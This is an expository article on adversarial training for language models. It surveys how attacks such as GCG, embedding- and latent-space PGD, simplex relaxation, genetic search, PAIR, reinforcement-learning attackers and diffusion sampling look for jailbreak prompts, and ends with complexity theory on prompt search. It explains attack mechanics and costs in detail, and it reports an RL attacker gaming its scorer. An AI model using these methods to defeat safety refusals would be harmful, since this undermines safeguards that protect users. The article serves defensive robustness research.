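# How reliably can we find worst-case inputs to language models for adversarial training

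## What adversarial training asks of an attack

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model more dependable by training it on inputs that an attack has chosen to make the model's loss as high as possible. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the output the trainer wants, and an attack is a procedure that searches for inputs with high loss. Trainers alternate between running the attack against the current model and adjusting the model to do better on the inputs the attack found. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers. It may also help language models, the systems behind chatbots, resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

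Adversarial training fixes the failures that the attack finds, and it fixes others only if the training generalizes. Nobody can run an exact search for the worst prompt to a language model, so trainers use substitutes, and the value of the training depends on how closely those substitutes approximate the exact search.

### How a language model processes a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token in the prompt with its number in a fixed vocabulary, the list of every token the model can handle. As *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes, the model then turns each number into an embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token position from the vectors it receives. These intermediate vectors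 are called hidden states.

From the last vector of the last layer the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-token phrase that calls for the name of Germany's capital: the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To write a reply, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

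$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. The prompt is a sequence of token IDs, which are integers from a list, but after the embedding step the model computes with continuous values. Much of the difficulty of attacking language models, and most of the shortcuts, come from this change from discrete to continuous values.

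### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[\, \max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

The pair $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct output, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over such pairs. The attack changes the input by $\delta$, which must come from the perturbation set $S(x)$ of allowed changes, and $L$ is the loss.

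The inner maximum in the formula is a search, with the weights held fixed, for the permitted change to the input that hurts the model most. The outer minimum is the weight update, which lowers the loss on the altered inputs while they are held fixed. In practice, a trainer attacks each example in a small batch, updates the weights once on the attacked versions, and goes on to the next batch. The attack has to run again after each update because an input that was worst for the old weights may not be worst for the new ones.

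If the loss is small even at the true maximum, no permitted change to the input can fool the model. This guarantee makes the formulation attractive, but it holds only for the true maximum. If an attack stops short of the maximum, it returns a lower loss, and training then reduces a number that understates the worst case, while the training curve looks just as good as it would with the true maximum.

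For images, Mądry and colleagues found reason to think the inner search was good enough. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into the perturbation set. They started it from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found many different local maxima, but the loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. Networks trained against PGD kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks in their tests, and 46% on small colour photographs. They acknowledged that gradient methods might miss isolated maxima with much higher loss.

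### Why text is different

Image attacks usually limit how much each pixel may change, for example to 8 steps on a scale of 255 (written 8/255). A picture of a cat altered that slightly still shows a cat, so the correct label stays the same. Within the limit, an attack can change every pixel by arbitrarily small amounts.

Text is discrete, so no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Small edits also don't reliably preserve meaning. One added "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete paraphrase leaves its meaning intact. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give another reason not to limit attacks on language models to small edits. An image classifier should answer differently for a cat and a dog, so it makes sense to limit how much an attacker can change the picture. A harmful reply is unwanted whatever prompt led to it, so researchers have almost always let the attacker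 write anything.

The search space is enormous even when an attack may add only 20 tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used by the Llama 2 models, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{90}$. Vocabularies have grown since. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,019 for GPT-4o, which raises the count to roughly $10^{102}$ and $10^{106}$. By contrast, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard attack on token sequences, runs for 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 tries in total, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

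A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make the search hopeless. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 intensity values, and if each may move up to 8 steps either way, the perturbation set holds about $10^{3780}$ pictures. PGD can still search this set because the gradient gives it a direction to move in at every point. With tokens, the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, but a substitution jumps to a different embedding. The attack can use the gradient to guess which swaps might work, but it still has to test them.

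### What the attack may choose from

Papers on language models use four main perturbation sets. The first two contain only text that somebody could type. A suffix attack keeps the user's request $x$ and appends a string $s$ of $k$ tokens, so its set is every $x \oplus s$ with $s \in \mathcal{V}^k$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ denotes concatenation. A rewriting attack may replace the whole request with another text with the same aim, for instance by wrapping it in a story. The set of rewritings has no formula. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) defines it as whatever an "attack oracle", a human expert or another AI system, produces from the original request.

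An embedding-space attack shifts the tokens' embedding vectors without changing the tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let the attack replace $E(v_i)$, the embedding of the $i$-th token, with $E(v_i)+\delta_i$ for any $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. Training against such attacks is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead trains against attacks that shift the hidden states at one or more layers.

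Both are relaxed attacks, which replace the choice among tokens with continuous values so that they can again use PGD, which is fast. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that generating one adversarial example with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, requires about 128 times as many passes through the model as generating one with their own method.

The radius matters when comparing such studies. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets it to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps. The perturbation set therefore formally contains the embeddings of every prompt of the same length, but the model trains only on the much smaller region that a few steps of PGD can reach.

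### The loss in training

With images, the inner search and the outer update work on the same quantity in opposite directions. Language-model training usually departs from this. Each training example holds a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $y_h$ and a safe reply $y_s$, which in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues is always the same one-sentence refusal. The inner search looks for the input $\hat{x}$ in the perturbation set that makes the harmful reply most probable. In other words it minimizes the target-string loss, $-\log p_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x})$. The outer update then minimizes a sum of three terms, averaged over the data:

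$$-\log p_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x}) \;+\; \log p_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the safe reply more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. The third uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$ to keep the model useful. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced this kind of loss in 2024, found that without the third term the model could end up refusing everything.

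Mazeika and colleagues wrote the second term as $-\log(1-p_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x}))$. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this form but dropped it because it gave them a considerably worse balance of robustness and usefulness. Hu and colleagues replaced the third term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities on ordinary prompts. More fundamentally, the attack is designed to make one particular harmful reply likely, rather than to make the safe reply as improbable as possible. Xhonneux and colleagues mention that alternative but leave it for later work. The usual procedure is therefore only loosely a min-max problem, and even a perfect inner search would not provide the original formula's guarantee.

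### What a failed attack can prove

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of test requests on which it obtains the unwanted behaviour. Since a real adversary can try several attacks and needs only one to work, *MIXAT* (2025) also reports an at-least-one success rate, the share of requests on which any attack in a fixed collection succeeds. On one 7-billion-parameter model trained with CAT, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but the at-least-one success rate was 70%.

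Both rates are lower bounds on the true worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks bound the worst case from below, while mathematical certificates bound it from above by proving that no permitted input can do more than a stated amount of damage. Certificates scale poorly even for image models, and for large language models the upper bound is mostly missing, so the evidence comes mostly from attacks. A successful attack shows a weakness, but when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

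In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this. They note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

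Researchers can at least test the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and running the same attack on it. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real defence is little evidence that the defence works. An older check was to remove all limits on the attacker. An unlimited attack on an image model should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture, so a failure showed that the evaluation was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often failed on them without considerable manual effort.

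Reported successes can also be misleading. Rando and colleagues observe that many automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. A successful embedding-space attack shows that some vectors produce the behaviour, but not that any text does.

### Four ways to miss the worst case

An attack used in training can fail to find the worst real input for four reasons, each needing a different fix. For example, a developer might want a chatbot never to explain how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door.

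The objective gap is the difference between the loss an attack optimizes and the behaviour that matters. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) define the adversary's aim as finding the prompt that maximizes the expected value of $h(x,y)$, an indicator of whether reply $y$ actually helps with harmful request $x$. This objective can't be differentiated directly, so most attacks minimize a target-string loss, which falls as an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is how to" becomes more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built GCG on this idea in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, noted that a prompt telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke also makes "Sure" more likely. Conversely, a reply that opens with a stern warning and then fully answers the harmful request looks like a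 failed attack under this loss. Training on refusals can also focus too narrowly on the opening. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced a compliant opening on models trained to refuse under attack, the chance of a refusal dropped sharply.

Suppose instead that the developer trains against every 20-token suffix, and the would-be burglar sends a three-page story about a retired locksmith. Even an exhaustive search of the perturbation set would not find this story, because the set contains only suffixes. The set gap is the difference between the perturbation set used in training and the inputs a real user can send. Relaxed attacks have this gap in both directions. *MIXAT* notes that the perturbed embeddings generally match no tokens, so the model trains on inputs that no user can send and may still miss some of the inputs that users do send.

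The search gap is an attack's failure to find a working input that is in the set it searches. Among the $10^{90}$ suffixes there may be one that gets the model to explain the lock, but the attack may still return one that does not after its 256,000 tries. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens, using cases where brute force found working inputs that the attacks of the time had missed. Of the four gaps, this is the only one that more computing power could in principle close by itself.

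The last problem is the coverage gap, the difference between the requests in the training data and all the requests the model will meet. For example, the data might include requests about door locks but none about bicycle locks. Hu and colleagues consider this gap the main reason that trained models stay fragile. They split the total error into a part from searching badly around each training request and a part from having too few requests, and they argue that research has concentrated on the first. Their evidence is that models that withstand optimized strings can still fail when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

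A past-tense request could also count as a rewriting that the perturbation set left out, so the line between the set gap and the coverage gap depends partly on how we classify such prompts. Hu and colleagues draw it based on whether a prompt exploits one particular model. An optimized suffix usually does, and tends to fail on other models. A question about how burglars used to open such locks uses ordinary language and is likely to work on many models, because they learned from much the same text.

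## How the three families of attack search

Token-space attacks edit a string of tokens, such as a suffix, and use gradients to guess which edits will help. Relaxed attacks search over continuous values by following the gradient. Search-based attacks write whole prompts, such as a plainly worded question about how burglars used to work, and revise them based on the target model's responses, without using gradients through the target.

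Counting passes through the model gives a common measure of how much compute the attacks use. A forward pass runs the model once on an input and gives the probability of a chosen reply, which determines the loss. A backward pass works back through the same calculation to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. One backward pass covers all these numbers at once, whereas an attacker without gradients would have to change each one separately and run the model again.

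### Swapping tokens with GCG

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and tries to lower the target-string loss. Tokens are discrete, so to get a gradient, GCG represents each one as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works for values between 0 and 1, so the attack can compute how the loss would change if another token's entry rose slightly.

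Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes and repeated the following steps 500 times. The counts assume a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current suffix. This gives a score for every token at every position, 640,000 scores in all.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose scores predict the largest fall in the loss.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's shortlist.
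4. Run a forward pass on each candidate to find its exact loss, and continue from the candidate with the lowest.

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes to the exact checks, because each of its 256,000 tries needs a forward pass, while the whole run needs only 500 backward passes. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) measured 0.3 GCG steps per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU, with only 256 candidates per step. At that speed, 500 steps take almost half an hour for a single request. Even the full 256,000 tries are fewer than the about 640,000 suffixes that differ from the starting suffix by one token.

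The scores in the first step come from a straight-line approximation. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $t$, and $E(i)$ the embedding of token $i$. Replacing the current token $x_t$ with token $i$ then changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L(x_t \to i) \;\approx\; g_t \cdot \big(E(i) - E(x_t)\big)$$

The gradient is the slope at the current token, so the estimate works best for tokens with nearby embeddings. Farther away, the slope may flatten or reverse.

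A toy example shows how this can go wrong. The embeddings are points on a line, the current token is at 0, and the loss at point $v$ is $3 - v + v^2/2$. At the current token, the loss is 3 and the slope is −1. Token A is at 1, where the estimate predicts a loss of 2 and the true loss is 2.5. Token B is at 4, where the estimate predicts a loss of −1, which is impossible for a negative log-probability, and the true loss is 7. The estimate therefore ranks B far ahead of A, although A lowers the loss and B more than doubles it. If the shortlist has room for both tokens, the exact check picks A, but if it has room for only one, GCG never tests A.

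Errors of this kind are common in practice. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted and true rankings of tokens within the shortlist over 640 samples. Agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Adding a penalty proportional to the distance between the old and new embeddings raised agreement to 0.285. In the toy case, any penalty above 1 per unit of distance would put A ahead of B.

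A gradient that ranks tokens poorly within the shortlist might still separate promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, which would make the shortlist useful. *ADAPT* (2026), which studied prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, partly supports this idea. The tokens with the best gradient scores accounted for more than their share of the swaps that lowered the loss. But further down the ranking, the rate of improvements was nearly constant, so any shortlist leaves many of them out. The gradient estimate also favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that did lower the loss.

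These errors waste GCG's search budget, but they don't affect how it scores a suffix, because it makes the final choice at each step by comparing exact losses. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient, which takes little compute, and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged.

GCG can still stop well short of the worst suffix. At each step it tests at most a tenth of the 5,120 swaps on its shortlists, and every swap changes only one token. If two tokens together form a phrase that defeats the model, but either one alone raises the loss, GCG can reach the phrase only by passing through a worse suffix. It can move to a worse suffix, because it takes the best of its 512 candidates even when the current suffix was better, but nothing steers it towards the one that leads to the phrase. GCG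 also keeps no record of the suffixes it has tested, and Li and colleagues found that about 6% of them were repeats.

A suffix found by GCG can also turn into different tokens when someone types it into a chat window. GCG works with token IDs, and if it picks "lo" followed by "ck", the resulting text is "lock", which the model's tokenizer may read as a single token. The model would then receive a different input from the one GCG tested. An attack can guard against this by converting its tokens to text and back, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) does with the tokens that its version of PGD finds.

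Zou and colleagues also extended GCG to search for one suffix that works on many requests. They summed the gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They could also sum gradients across models that shared a vocabulary. Longer runs sometimes made the suffix less effective on models outside the search, even as its loss on the models used in the search kept falling. A better score on one model can therefore mean that the suffix fits that model's quirks more closely.

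### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

A trainer who needs a new attack for each training example can't usually spend half an hour on each. Embedding-space attacks cost far less. In the version that Xhonneux and colleagues use for CAT, the attack repeatedly updates the shift $\delta$ that it adds to the prompt's embeddings:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta\big(y_h \mid E(x)+\delta^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

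The gradient shows which way to move each coordinate to make the harmful reply $y_h$ more likely. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every coordinate moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then limits the length of the shift at each token to $\varepsilon$. For example, if the shift has length 0.15 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the projection shrinks it by a third. Each step moves all the tokens in the prompt, whereas a GCG step changes only one.

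Xhonneux and colleagues run ten of these steps, which take ten forward and ten backward passes. They estimate that R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes per example, based on 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, which matches five GCG steps. A full GCG attack runs 500 steps, so it needs nearly 13,000 times as many passes as their ten steps.

Ten steps may not reach the highest loss within the allowed distance. Even if they do, rounding each vector to the nearest token may not produce a working prompt. If every other token lies more than $2\varepsilon$ from the original, the original is still the nearest token to any point within $\varepsilon$ of it, so rounding would return the prompt that the attack started from.

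Latent-space attacks use the same kind of search deeper in the model. Split the model into two parts: $f$ turns the prompt into hidden states at some layer, and $g$ turns those hidden states into a reply. The attack adds $\delta$ between the two. It can have either of two aims:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y_s\big) \qquad\quad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y_h\big)$$

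An untargeted attack pushes the model away from the safe reply $y_s$ in whatever direction does so fastest. If a user asks how to open the neighbour's lock, the attack does equally well if the model produces instructions or gibberish, as long as the refusal becomes unlikely. A targeted attack pushes the model towards the harmful reply.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted form and usually attacked a fairly early layer. They acknowledged that some hidden states do not correspond to any real input, but saw this as an advantage because the attack might trigger failures for which nobody has found a prompt. To keep the search out of irrelevant regions, they clipped the altered values to the range that occurred in the current batch of ordinary inputs. Clipping keeps each value plausible on its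 own, but there may still be no prompt that produces the combination.

The targeted form comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Attacking several layers worked better than attacking one, and they settled on four layers spread through the model, each with its own limit. In their jailbreak experiments, the attack both raised the probability of the harmful reply and lowered that of the refusal. It changed hidden states only at the prompt's positions, because the attack and the weight update use different replies to the prompt.

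Sheshadri and colleagues report that refusal training with embedding perturbations took about nine times as much compute as refusal training without any attack. Adding latent perturbations did not noticeably increase that figure.

### Relaxing the choice of token and rounding back

A third kind of relaxed attack stays closer to the vocabulary and is designed to end with real tokens. GCG uses the one-hot vector only to obtain a gradient, but Geisler and colleagues let the vector take intermediate values. At each position, the attack gives every token in the vocabulary a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to one. The set of these weightings is called the probability simplex, and its corners are the actual tokens. If a position has a weight of 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog", the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings.

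After each gradient step, the weights may be negative or fail to add up to one, so the attack moves them to the nearest point on the simplex. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero. For three tokens with weights 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, subtracting 0.2 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This removes most tokens from consideration. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, it left about 10 of roughly 65,000 possible tokens at each position.

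A second projection keeps the weights from being too evenly spread by limiting their Gini index, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and 0.42 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The attack tightens this limit at first, then loosens and tightens it in cycles. It can also vary the length of the suffix by gradually fading tokens in or out of the model's attention calculation.

At the end of every step, the attack rounds each position to the token with the most weight, runs the model on the resulting sequence and records the loss. When the search ends, it returns the best sequence found. Each step therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with GCG's 512 exact checks. Geisler and colleagues ran about 28 steps per second, averaged over 25 prompts attacked in parallel, and reported matching GCG's results up to ten times faster.

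Rounding can make the attack fail because a low loss between two tokens does not imply a low loss at either of them. Suppose one token lies at 0 on a line, another lies at 1, and the loss at point $v$ is $0.1 + 20(v-0.4)^2$. The relaxed attack converges to 0.4, a mixture of 0.6 of the first token and 0.4 of the second. The loss there is 0.1, which gives the target reply a probability of about 90%. Rounding gives the first token, where the loss is 3.3 and the probability is below 4%. The second token would be worse, with a loss of 7.3.

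The problem is worse with 20 positions, because the attack has adjusted the mixture at each position to suit the other 19, and rounding changes all of them together. Geisler and colleagues found that the attack could run for many steps before its rounded prompt improved, and they concluded that effective real prompts appear much harder to find than relaxed ones. The attack scores the rounded prompt exactly, so it doesn't count a relaxed success as a real one, but it may find no real prompt that works.

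Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the loss from rounding, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two early ones, GBDA and PEZ. GBDA learns a probability for each token and draws random mixtures that come closer to single tokens as a temperature setting falls. Geisler and colleagues point out that nothing forces the learned probabilities themselves to settle on one token. PEZ keeps continuous embeddings but rounds them before each gradient calculation, then applies the gradient to the unrounded version. The gradient is therefore calculated at real tokens, but many small updates may leave the rounded prompt unchanged before one changes it abruptly. In Zou and colleagues' tests, neither method made a model produce any of the target harmful strings exactly.

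Later methods penalize solutions that lie far from the tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) adds a penalty for the difference between the relaxed weights and their rounded version. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) work directly with embeddings. They observe that the results of an earlier embedding-space attack could not be rounded into usable suffixes, so they pull each vector towards the average of all token embeddings before rounding it to the nearest token. Most tokens in the models they examined cluster around this average, so the pull keeps the search near them. But it doesn't draw the vector towards any particular token, so the loss can still jump when the vector is rounded.

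Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks brittle for this reason. They generally recommend methods that work on text directly, even though they had full access to some of the models they attacked.

### Writing and revising whole prompts

Search-based attacks can change an entire prompt in one step, including its language, its story and the reason it gives for asking. They also need less access to the target model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can compute gradients inside the model, attackers who can see its token probabilities, and attackers who see only its replies. The gradient methods described so far all need the first kind of access, but search-based attacks often need only the replies.

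A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of prompts, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and returns the most promising to the pool. Random changes to words would mostly produce nonsense, so Nasr and colleagues have a language model write the new versions. They give the model a selection of earlier attempts, with their scores and the target's responses, and it writes eight new prompts at a time. A second language model, the critic, rates each result from 1 to 10 and comments on it. The algorithm stores the best prompts separately by length and diversity, so that one early success doesn't crowd out different approaches.

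The score has to show progress before an attack succeeds, because if it records only success or failure, every failed prompt gets the same score and the algorithm searches at random. Nasr and colleagues also found log-probabilities unhelpful for guiding the search, so they used a critic instead. They used this attack on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. They think the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters little.

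The starting prompts in a genetic attack may matter more than the evolution that follows. *AutoDAN*, another genetic attack, starts from jailbreaks written by people. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) attributes most of AutoDAN's success to these prompts and only a modest amount to the later evolution. Such an attack may fail because neither its starting prompts nor its mutations included a strategy that would work.

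Iterative rewriting works without the pool. In PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt, sees how the target responds and writes an improved one. The title of their paper gives the number of queries as twenty, compared with 256,000 for GCG. Each attempt can draw on the previous reply. For example, if the target objects that the user might be a burglar, the next prompt can make the user a locksmith. But with so few attempts, the attack covers only a handful of ideas, all of which come readily to the attacker model.

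Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, which the previous two methods leave fixed, making the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. For each request, Nasr and colleagues ran 32 separate sessions. In each session the attacker had five tries, saw the response and score after each, and received credit for its best one. That makes at least 160 queries to the target per request, in addition to the compute needed to train the attacker. The attacker was a model without safety training, and it was also given the methods section of the paper describing the defence it was attacking.

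This approach can work from the target's replies alone, but most of the scores Nasr and colleagues used also drew on the probability the target gave to a chosen string. For two jailbreak defences, they combined this probability with a classifier's judgement of whether the reply was harmful. An attack that uses such a score needs more access to the target than its output suggests, and has the same objective gap as GCG.

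Training the attacker on a score also rewards it for exploiting the score's weaknesses. Against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, the attacker could choose both the prompt and the word the target was supposed to produce. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised the score but gave little evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues had to check successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

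Learning can also stall at the start. In attacks on another defence, Data Sentinel, the target refused all the early prompts and the scores were uniformly low. The attacker made rapid progress only after it found a few prompts that partly worked. If a run never produces such a prompt, its failure is weak evidence that none exists.

### Sampling prompts from a diffusion language model

An ordinary language model estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a reply given a prompt. An attacker wants the reverse, $p(x \mid y)$, to find prompts that would lead to a given harmful reply. Models that write from left to right don't provide this directly. A diffusion language model can provide it because it starts from a fully masked or random sequence and fills in all positions over a series of steps, using text on both sides of each gap.

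*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* turns this into an attack. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the whole sequence, prompt and reply together. The attack then overwrites the predicted reply with the desired harmful one, and the model continues refining the prompt. After 64 steps, the model has written a prompt that fits the fixed reply. The experiments sampled 2,000 such prompts for each request without querying the target model, then tested them on it.

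Generating the prompts takes 128,000 passes through the diffusion model, about half as many as GCG makes through its target. The attacker can generate the prompts in parallel, because they don't depend on one another, and can reuse them on any number of targets.

If $\alpha$ is the chance that one sample works on a given target, then the chance that at least one of $N$ samples works is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

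With 2,000 samples, the chance of finding at least one working prompt is about 86% if one prompt in 1,000 works and 18% if one in 10,000 does. The method therefore depends on whether the diffusion model ever generates prompts that defeat the target. It will probably miss strings of odd tokens that exploit one model's quirks, because such strings are rare in its training text. Because the sampling doesn't use the target's replies, the attack also can't build on a prompt that nearly works.

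Some design choices affect $\alpha$ considerably. Diffusion models trained to answer questions were poor attackers, apparently because that training had weakened their ability to work backwards from a reply. The experiments therefore used models without that training. Attacks also succeeded less often when the original request was fixed at the start of the prompt than when they could reword it freely, partly because the diffusion model tended to write a refusal straight after the fixed request.

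The same formula applies to mistakes by the judge. If an automated judge mislabels one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, and the errors are independent, then 2,000 samples give an 18% chance of at least one false success. After a manual check, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their automated judge reported might be false. Any attack that makes many attempts and counts the best one needs a more accurate judge than an attack that makes a single attempt.

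### Access, cost and typical failures

Developers have full access to their own models, so for adversarial training the main constraint is usually compute. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot often sees only its replies and so can't run GCG on it directly, but can run GCG on an open model and hope the suffix also works on the chatbot. The figures in the table are for one request and use the settings described above where available.

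| Attack | Access to the target | Cost per input | Real text? | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes | Yes, if the tokens survive conversion to text and back | The shortlist omits a useful token, or two tokens must change together |
| Embedding-space PGD | Gradients | 10 forward and 10 backward passes in CAT | No | The vectors it finds match no prompt |
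| Latent-space PGD | Gradients and hidden states | Similar to embedding-space PGD | No | No prompt produces the hidden states it finds |
| PGD on the simplex | Gradients | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step, often for many steps | Yes, after rounding | The attack works on a mixture of tokens and stops working after rounding |
| Genetic search with a language model | Replies | 8 new prompts per round, plus calls to the mutating model and the critic | Yes | The right idea never enters the pool, or the critic gives poor guidance |
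| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Replies | Tens of queries | Yes | It tries only a few ideas familiar to the attacker model |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies, often with probabilities | At least 160 queries, plus training the attacker | Yes | It exploits the score, or finds no early success to learn from |
| Diffusion sampling | None to write prompts; replies to test them | 2,000 samples of 64 steps each, plus testing | Yes | The diffusion model rarely writes the kind of prompt that works |

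## What theory says about finding the worst prompt

None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the worst prompt in its perturbation set. A better algorithm might find it more often, and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, can show the limits of what any algorithm could do. Its results mostly concern the hardest cases, so they can rule out a method that is fast on every model but not one that is fast on the models people train.

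### Why no fast search works on every model

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Prompt search fits this definition because anyone with access to the model can check a prompt by running the model and reading off the loss. Finding the prompt may be much harder. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes easy checking combined with hard generation as the hallmark of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that are also in NP. A fast algorithm for one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

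Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that prompt search is NP-complete. Given a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and some queries with desired answers, the problem is to decide whether some prompt within a length limit, placed before each query, brings the average loss down to a given threshold. The length limit may be any fixed power of the answer's length. The problem is NP-complete even with a single query and answer, and it remains so if the model always picks its most likely token. GCG's task is the same when it attacks one request with one target reply, except that its string goes after the request.

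The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Suppose a host must draw up a guest list that meets conditions such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Each condition offers three options, and at least one must hold. 3-SAT asks whether any list meets all the conditions. Yu and colleagues turn such a puzzle, with $N$ guests and $M$ conditions, into a transformer:

1. The vocabulary has one token for each guest and one for each condition. A guest whose token makes up at least $1/N$ of the text is invited, and a guest whose token is absent or very rare is not.
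2. The first layer averages over all the tokens in the text, which gives each guest's share.
3. The target reply has one step per condition. At each step, the model strongly favours the correct next token only if the shares meet that condition.
4. The loss threshold is $\ln 2$, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for the whole reply.

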